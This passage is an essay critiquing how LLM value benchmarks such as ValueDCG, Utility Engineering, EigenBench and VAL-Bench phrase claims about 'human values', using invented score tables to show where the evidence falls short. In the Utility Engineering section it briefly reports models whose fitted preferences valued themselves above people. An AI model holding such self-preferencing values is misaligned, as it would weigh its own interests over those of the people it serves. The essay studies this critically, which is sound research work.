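If *a* is the score for the answer and *r* is the score for the reason, the discriminator-critique gap is the average of |*a* − *r*| over all the questions. Zhang and colleagues' introduction treats a smaller gap as a sign of fuller understanding, but their method section concedes that a model weak in both abilities also has a small gap. Invented scores out of 100 make the problem plain:

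| Model | Know what | Know why | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at both | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Strong at both | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Smaller model | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Larger model | 70 | 95 | 25 |

The larger model does better than the smaller one on both abilities, but the gap between its two abilities is wider. Anyone who judged understanding by the gap alone would conclude that the larger model understands less.

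*ValueDCG*, the 2025 conference version, reports in its abstract that the two abilities, "know what" and "know why", don't grow in line with model size, and concludes that larger models are therefore less able to understand human values. The 2023 abstract reported instead that size had a large effect on "know what", while "know why" stayed high throughout. The 2023 version tested five models and the 2025 version tested four, so the results may simply have changed. But to tell whether larger models understand values less well, a reader needs the separate score for each ability, which the gap between them doesn't show.

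The title also changed, from "Measuring Value Understanding" to "Framework for Investigating Human Value Understanding Ability". "Investigating" is more cautious than "measuring", but the new title adds the word "human". Schwartz's surveys provide human data that support the choice of values, though incompletely, because the 2023 paper lists spirituality where Schwartz's standard ten have universalism. The surveys don't show whether GPT-4's answers express those values as people understand them.

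GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, compared the models' answers with them, and was itself one of the five models tested in 2023. If it tends to describe benevolence in the same way each time, it has an advantage over a model that describes benevolence equally well in other terms. The finding that models understand harmful values such as power poorly is also ambiguous, because it could mean only that they understand power differently from GPT-4.

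The missing premise is that GPT-4's answers and reasons represent human understanding of these values. Researchers could test this by asking people to read the baseline answers without labels and say which value each one expresses. They could also ask other people to write their own reasons, then score the models against those instead of GPT-4's. If the scores stayed about the same, "understanding of human values" would be a much fairer description. Until then, the data support only a claim about how closely the models' explanations resemble GPT-4's.

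### Coherent preferences that aren't human

*Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, draws a different conclusion from coherence, that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense. The researchers repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model prefers it. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, for example, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 predict that it will prefer A to C. Such numbers fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

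"Utility Engineering" reports coherent preferences that it calls shocking, including cases in which a model valued itself above people, so it doesn't treat coherence as a sign of good values. Its conclusion rests instead on the premise that a model's forced choices reflect something that guides its behaviour elsewhere. The paper offers some evidence for this from open-ended questions. Stronger evidence would come from tasks in which nobody asks the model what it prefers, such as dividing a budget or scheduling patients.

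The claim about people enters with the researchers' proposed remedy, which was to train a model toward the preferences of a citizen assembly. A language model simulated the citizens using census data. The abstract mentions "a citizen assembly" without the word "simulated", so someone who reads only the abstract may think the citizens were real people. To show that the trained model agrees with citizens, the researchers would have to ask real citizens for their preferences.

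### Claims that name their reference

It is possible to use models as judges and still make a claim that fits the evidence. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2026), in *EigenBench*, measure how well models follow a constitution like Anthropic's, except that the user supplies it. The models judge each other's answers to a set of scenarios, and a method called EigenTrust combines the judgments. It gives more weight to the judgments of models that the others rate highly. If *t*ᵢ is model *i*'s final score and *c*ᵢⱼ is the share of its approval that it gives to model *j*, the scores satisfy

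*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*c*ᵢⱼ.

In this simplified, invented example, models A and B read the constitution in one way and model C reads it in another:

| Judge | Approval for A | Approval for B | Approval for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| **Final score** | **0.40** | **0.40** | **0.20** |

A's score, for instance, is 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.40. C comes last because the other two models outnumber it. If C has understood the constitution and the other two share a misreading, the scores are wrong, and the models' judgments would not reveal the error.

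In *EigenBench*, Chang and colleagues use no ground-truth labels, because they designed the method for traits on which reasonable judges can disagree. They therefore also collected human judgments to validate the scores. This evidence supports the premise that the models' consensus resembles the judgment of those people, and the October claim about VAL-Bench lacked evidence of this kind. The *EigenBench* claim is also well worded, because "alignment to the given constitution" identifies what the models were compared with and leaves readers free to reject that constitution.

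Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) need even less outside evidence in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, because they ask only which values a model puts first. Their program, ConflictScope, takes a set of values from the user and generates scenarios in which two of them conflict. If a model favoured honesty over loyalty in 140 of 200 such scenarios, a researcher could report that result without knowing what people would or should do. The paper's title refers to the priorities of language models and doesn't mention human values.

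The claim still depends on premises about the scenarios. A scenario might make honesty unusually easy to choose, for example if a lie would spare a friend mild embarrassment but cost a stranger his savings. Readers could check for this by looking at a sample of scenarios. Such an error would affect what we learn about the model's priorities, but it wouldn't turn the result into a claim about people. Moore and colleagues similarly limit their title to whether models are consistent over value-laden questions.

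### When other people cite the result

Citations can misstate even a carefully worded result. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2020 that the language models of the time had a "promising but incomplete" ability to predict basic human ethical judgments in the ETHICS dataset. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues cited the same work as highlighting the "incapacity" of such models to show ethical alignment with human values. The citation changed both the result, from incomplete ability to incapacity, and what was tested, from predicting judgments to alignment. The original title, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, may have encouraged the second change.

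This citation made models look worse than the original result did, so the problem isn't only that citations make models look better. In both cases, the reader doesn't learn what the researchers compared the models with, which in ETHICS was mostly online workers' answers.

Quotations can also go out of date when a paper is revised. Someone who saved VAL-Bench in October 2025 can still quote its sentence about embodying human values, though the researchers have since replaced it. A reader who checks the current version won't find the sentence and may wonder who made the mistake. Citing the version and its date would prevent this. So would describing the comparison, as in "the models took the same position on both questions", because that description stays accurate even if the title changes.

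### An overstated sentence, rewritten

The October abstract ended by promising a comparison of how reliably language models embody human values. This version stays within the data:

VAL-Bench compares how often language models take the same position, or no position, when two questions favour opposite sides of a dispute described in English Wikipedia.

The words "or no position" show that a model can score well by refusing. "Take the same position" describes something the judge can find in the answers, whereas "embody" suggests a lasting trait. The mention of English Wikipedia shows where the disputes came from, so readers can decide how far to generalize.

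The rewritten sentence doesn't mention human values because nobody collected data on them. Suppose a researcher asked a representative sample of Canadian adults about 300 of the disputes, and a model sided with the majority in both of its answers on 210 of them. The researcher could then add, "On 210 of 300 disputes, the model consistently took the side that most Canadian adults favoured." If Canadians were closely divided on many of the 300, the researcher should report that too, along with how often the model refused.
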